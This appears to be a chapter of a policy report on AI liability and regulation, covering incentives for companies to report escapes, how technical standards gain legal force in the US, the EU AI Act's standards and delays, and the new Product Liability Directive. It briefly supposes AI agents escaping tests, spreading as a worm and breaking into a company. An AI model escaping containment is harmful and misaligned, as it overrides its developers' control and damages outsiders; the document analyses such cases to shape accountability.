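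The Air Force's division of evidence offers a reasonable compromise. Courts could have the agents' transcripts, the network logs and the internal messages, which exist whether or not anyone admits fault. The confidential interviews and the investigators' analysis could not be used in damages suits. Unlike the Air Force, an agency investigating AI accidents should publish its analysis, because other developers need to learn from it. The agency would also need powers to demand evidence, since companies with the most to hide would be the most tempted to refuse a voluntary investigation.

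Protection for AI companies should be narrower than protection for pilots. A pilot who ignores a danger is usually on board and at risk too, while an AI developer's mistakes may harm only strangers. Employees who report their own errors deserve protection from punishment, but the company should still pay for the damage.

Penalties for near misses are harder to reconcile with reporting. In the earlier example based on Gabriel Weil's proposal, a company with $1bn to lose faced $450m in punitive damages for each minor escape of a computer worm. If outsiders discover only 20% of the escapes that the company hides, hiding one costs it an expected $90m. The company will therefore report an escape only if the penalty for a reported escape is below $90m. But at $90m, the better containment saves the company only about $22m, which is less than the $40m it costs, so the company won't install it. Raising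 the penalty for hidden escapes to $2.25bn would bring the expected cost of hiding one up to $450m, but the company couldn't pay more than $1bn.

Better detection strengthens the incentives to report escapes and to install the containment. If outside assessors and tamper-proof logs revealed 60% of hidden escapes, a legislature could charge a company almost $270m for a reported escape and the company would still prefer to report it. The containment would then save the company about $51m, enough to make it worth installing.

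## How technical standards gain legal force

If the victims of an escaped computer worm sue its developer for negligence, the court has to decide how good the containment should have been. Judges and jurors are rarely engineers, so lawyers on both sides will look for a written standard. A voluntary standard can become binding through a contract, a statute or a court's view of what reasonable care requires.

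A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. If a standard calls for a wall 5 millimetres thick on a compressed-air tank, and a factory orders a tank "built to the standard", the factory can reject one with a 4-millimetre wall or sue the maker for breach of contract. But a visitor hurt when the tank bursts is not a party to the contract and usually can't enforce it. Military safety standards bind suppliers mainly through contracts, so they protect outsiders only as far as the buyer insists on compliance.

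A statute can require every pressure tank to meet a technical standard, which lets inspectors act before one bursts. Most American states have written at least part of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler and pressure vessel code into law. Choosing which edition to cite is difficult because a fixed edition can go out of date. A federal workplace rule on compressed-air tanks still cited the 1968 edition more than fifty years later. Citing the latest edition avoids this, but it lets a private committee change the law without a vote by legislators. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, follows this approach. It gives a defence to a company that discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, or with a similar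 recognised framework.

Even if no contract or statute makes the standard binding, the injured visitor can show it to a jury as evidence of what a careful maker would have done. This use of standards is important for American AI developers because hardly any American law requires them to meet a detailed technical standard.

### AI standards in negligence cases

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States. American courts judge negligence by whether conduct was reasonable, and they could use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to decide. The framework's 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests that companies make a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Leading developers have publicly acknowledged such risks and promised to work on shared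 safety standards. But many appeared to have no plan for halting a system, so Kierans and colleagues conclude that those developers were probably already breaching a duty of care.

An important precedent is a 1932 case about two tugboats, one of them the *T. J. Hooper*, that lost coal barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the owners of these two tugs liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution.

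An AI company therefore can't excuse its lack of a plan by pointing out that its competitors had none. But the tugboat case gives weaker support to the claim that NIST's framework defines reasonable care, because Hand relied on the low cost of a radio compared with the value of the barges and cargo it could save, not on a written standard. A court would probably make the same comparison for AI. In the earlier worm example, a developer that refused to spend $40m on containment that would remove $80m of expected harm would look careless with or without a standard.

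Kierans and colleagues also go too far in saying that a company without a plan would be liable for any damage that follows. A victim has to show that the missing plan made a difference. A plan for halting dangerous models would probably have helped if staff had noticed a worm spreading and nobody had the authority to stop the test, but it would have been irrelevant if an AI summary had left out a patient's allergy.

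Even where the framework is relevant, it requires little. NIST lets companies apply it to suit their needs and resources, and a company could satisfy the suggestion about halting with a one-page plan that nobody reads. Kierans and colleagues accept that the framework provides no clear template for frontier developers. They want NIST to write one, auditors to check compliance, and the government to cap the liability of certified companies, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear operators. A cap that depends on certification is easier to defend than a cap alone. But if certification mostly covers paperwork, it would reduce a company's exposure to damages without making its model safer.

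Breaking a standard usually hurts a company in court more than following one helps it. In most American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. Ignoring a voluntary standard is only evidence of negligence. Following either is normally evidence of care but not a complete defence. Congress wrote this into the car safety law, so a carmaker that meets a federal standard can still be liable.

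In exceptional cases, a federal safety standard can block a lawsuit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court voted five to four to block a lawsuit over a car without a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the majority held that a jury could not take that choice away. A federal AI standard that offered developers a choice of safeguards might block lawsuits in the same way, even if Congress had not meant it to.

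Using companies' own promises against them has another drawback. Kierans and colleagues say that public commitments strengthen the case for treating a standard as reasonable care. If courts agree, a company's lawyers will advise it to promise less, or more vaguely. A standard written by an outside body doesn't have this problem.

### The European method

The European Union uses statutes, but it tries to avoid both fixed editions and handing the law over to committees. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, describe how legislators leave the technical detail to standards. For the AI Act, the method works like this:

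1. The law sets *essential requirements* in general terms. People must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively, for example, but the Act doesn't specify how. "High-risk" covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, as well as safety functions in products such as medical devices.
2. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn these requirements into steps that a company can follow and an outsider can check. It did so in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025.
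3. A committee writes a draft, national standards bodies and others comment on it, the national bodies vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result.
4. The Commission checks that the standard reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
5. A company that follows the cited standard gets a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows that it doesn't.

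A standard that has been through this process is a *harmonised standard*. It is still voluntary, because a company may meet the essential requirements in some other way, but the company must then show that its method meets them. For an air tank, the law might require an adequate margin against bursting, and the standard might specify 5 millimetres of steel. Engineers can revise the thickness without asking Parliament to amend the law, and the Commission can refuse to cite a bad revision.

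### Why rights are harder to standardise than safety

This method suits products whose dangers are physical, such as HIV tests, where everyone agrees that a missed infection is a failure. Pouget and Zuhdi cite the Commission's own specifications for these tests, which set out how many experiments to run, who should perform them and what results a test must achieve.

The AI Act also protects fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. Fairness can be defined in more than one way, and better testing can't settle which definition is right. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 from the first group and 20 from the second are qualified. A hiring tool that makes no mistakes would select 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. This is fair if fairness means that every qualified applicant has the same chance, but not if it means that both groups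 should have the same selection rate. To select 35% of each group, the tool would have to reject 15 qualified people from the first group and accept 15 unqualified people from the second.

According to Pouget and Zuhdi, standards writers at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set limits of this kind because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital rights groups agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could set the limits itself, with help from civil society. For instance, it might decide that a consistent 20% gap between groups' scores in job evaluations requires investigation, and set a lower figure for access to medical care.

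Health and safety standards for AI are also hard to write. IEC 61508, the source of safety integrity levels, recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems because engineers can't verify it piece by piece. The Commission's research centre assessed eight promising AI standards and rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail. The only advantage health and safety standards have is that people mostly agree on what counts as harm.

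### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act's high-risk duties depend on what a system is for, so they don't fit a model with no fixed purpose. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are stricter for the most capable models. The Commission relied on a code of practice instead of harmonised standards, and independent experts drafted it with companies and civil society. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept, and tests its models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

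Signing a code of practice has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard, because codes do not give a presumption of conformity under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. A developer may still rely on an approved code to show that it complies, and a developer that refuses to sign must show compliance another way.

The experts wrote the code in about nine months, whereas the first harmonised standard took more than three years from the Commission's request to publication. The code was faster partly because it largely leaves the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, to the developers. The Commission's AI Office must therefore judge whether their answers are good enough. The Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and about three weeks after that date the Commission began asking companies about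 their safety practices. Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute said in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that these companies reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### The military exclusion

The Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European army bought the automatic drone gun, the gun's classifier would need no conformity assessment under the Act. *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify as saying that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are "de facto mandatory". How much these standards protect people depends on what each army demands.

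Gambula says that the Act applies as soon as someone uses a military system for civilian purposes, even briefly. For example, it would apply if an airport borrowed the gun's camera and classifier to watch for drones. But a critic told Besliu that by then regulators may be unable to establish how the developers collected the data and trained the model. Some of the data may also be classified. An army that expects to sell or lend a system to civilians would do better to keep the records the Act requires from the start.

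### When the standards were late

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's deadline. In October 2025 they adopted what *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional and temporary measure". If a draft did well in public consultation, they could skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to follow a standard with faults that commenters have already pointed out.

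The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It covers quality management, so it sets no limit on how often a company's AI may fail. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for consultation that month. The drafts on bias and data quality had not reached that stage, as one would expect if standards on rights are the hardest to write.

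The high-risk duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The European Commission (2025) had proposed postponing them, citing the missing standards and delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. The amendment took effect six days before the deadline and moved the duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved the duties from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

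Many systems will have longer than December 2027 to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements. A company that puts a hiring tool on the market before then can keep selling the same version without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then put off improvements that would count as significant changes. But they may not rely on it for long, because few companies will want to sell a hiring tool with a two-year-old model.

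The EU could legally have applied the essential requirements on time without the missing standards, because harmonised standards are voluntary. Companies would have had to work out for themselves how to meet the requirements, which would have been expensive, especially for small companies, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted the requirements differently. The Commission could also have written its own technical rules, known as common specifications, but those were late as well. The EU chose to postpone the high-risk requirements, so nobody has to meet them in the meantime.

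### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), remains on schedule and covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording left out products launched on 9 December itself, but a correction in May 2026 included them. Each member state has to pass its own law to apply the directive. In March, Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Germany and the Netherlands had published proposals.

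Under the directive, software is a product, whether it is built into a machine or supplied on its own. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts deciding this must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the effect of other products that people connect to it, and any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

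Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool for discharge summaries that runs on another developer's model. The tool omits a patient's penicillin allergy, and a doctor later gives the patient penicillin. The patient can claim compensation from the tool's maker, and also from the model's developer if a defect in the model made the tool defective. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either one. Neither company can use a contract to avoid the claim, and neither can pay less because the doctor also made a mistake. If everyone liable is insolvent, the member state may compensate the patient through a special fund.

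The patient still has to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This could be very hard with a neural network, so the directive gives claimants some help:

- *Disclosure.* Once the patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the tool was defective.
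- *Breach of a safety rule.* The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of a rule on accuracy would probably count, but a breach of a rule on labelling AI-generated text would not.
- *Obvious malfunction.* The same presumption applies if the tool plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- *Typical harm.* If the tool was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other. An allergic reaction after a missing allergy warning is a clear example.
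- *Excessive difficulty.* If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show, for example, that the doctor had read about the allergy elsewhere in the patient's record and prescribed penicillin anyway.

Making claims easier to win also gives companies more reason to prevent harm. In the worm example under strict liability, the $40m containment isn't worth buying if only 40% of such accidents lead to successful claims, but at 60% it saves a rich company $48m.

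The presumption about safety rules connects regulation to liability. A patient who can show that a company broke a safety rule doesn't have to explain how the network lost the allergy. But the AI Act's high-risk requirements won't apply to AI medical devices until almost 20 months after the directive takes effect. Patients injured before then can't rely on those requirements, though they can still rely on the law on medical devices. Even after that, the requirements won't cover a device that was already on the market and whose design hasn't changed.

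Following a harmonised standard, by contrast, does not protect a company from claims. The presumption of conformity covers the AI Act's requirements, and a court may still find that the product lacked the safety people were entitled to expect. The directive has a defence for defects that result from obeying the law, but harmonised standards are voluntary.

Another defence may matter more for AI. A company is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. Developers of general-purpose models will be tempted to use it because they often learn what a model can do only after release. The defence is weaker for an online model because the company must keep up with scientific knowledge while it controls the model. A company also remains liable for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure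 to supply an update needed for safety.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

Under the European Union's product liability rules, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Gibson Dunn points out that the rules do not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss, so an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool can't use them. Hugging Face can't use them either, because it is a company. If a test agent escapes, its developer can also defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market.

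The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including claims for discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and presumed that a company that refused had failed in its duty of care. In some cases they could also have presumed that the company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The proposal was more modest than the Product Liability Directive because victims would still have had to base their claims on fault.

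The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament on 22 October 2026 that national governments had been very reluctant and no agreement was in sight, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover some of the same issues. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone.

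*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, calling the withdrawal "a big mistake" in the same debate. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The new directive will treat software much like the charger, which weakens her comparison. She has a stronger argument for a law that also covers testing and development, where the Hugging Face attack began. Sam Altman has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

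Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet" and that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Her argument is weak for now, because an amendment on which she led Parliament's work postponed much of that rulebook. It will be stronger once the high-risk duties apply, although those duties still won't provide compensation to anyone.

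### What each law covers in the meantime

The delays affect different victims in different ways:

| Harm | Rules meant to prevent it | Route to compensation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI medical device first sold in January 2027 injures a patient | Medical-device law; the AI Act's high-risk duties only if the design changes significantly after August 2028 | Product Liability Directive |
| A hiring tool discriminates against an applicant | Equality law; high-risk duties from December 2027 at the earliest | Equality law |
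| An agent escapes from a test and breaks into a company | Duties on general-purpose models, unless the exemption for research applies | National law, usually with proof of fault |

The liability directive could start on time because a court can decide whether a product was as safe as people were entitled to expect without waiting for a committee to finish a standard. Supporters of liability can fairly say that a government relying on regulation alone would have had much less to offer the patient during the delay.

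But the patient gets nothing until after the injury, and liability under the directive does not help the applicant or the company. Equality law does help the applicant, because it moves the burden of proof to the employer once there are facts that suggest discrimination. However, the applicant has to find those facts first, which the withdrawn directive would have made easier.

Even the patient's claim depends on regulation. The directive lets a court order a company to hand over evidence it has, but a company that never kept logs can't produce them. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the EU postponed that duty along with the others. It could have let this one start on time, because software companies have kept logs for decades and most could have begun without a finished standard.
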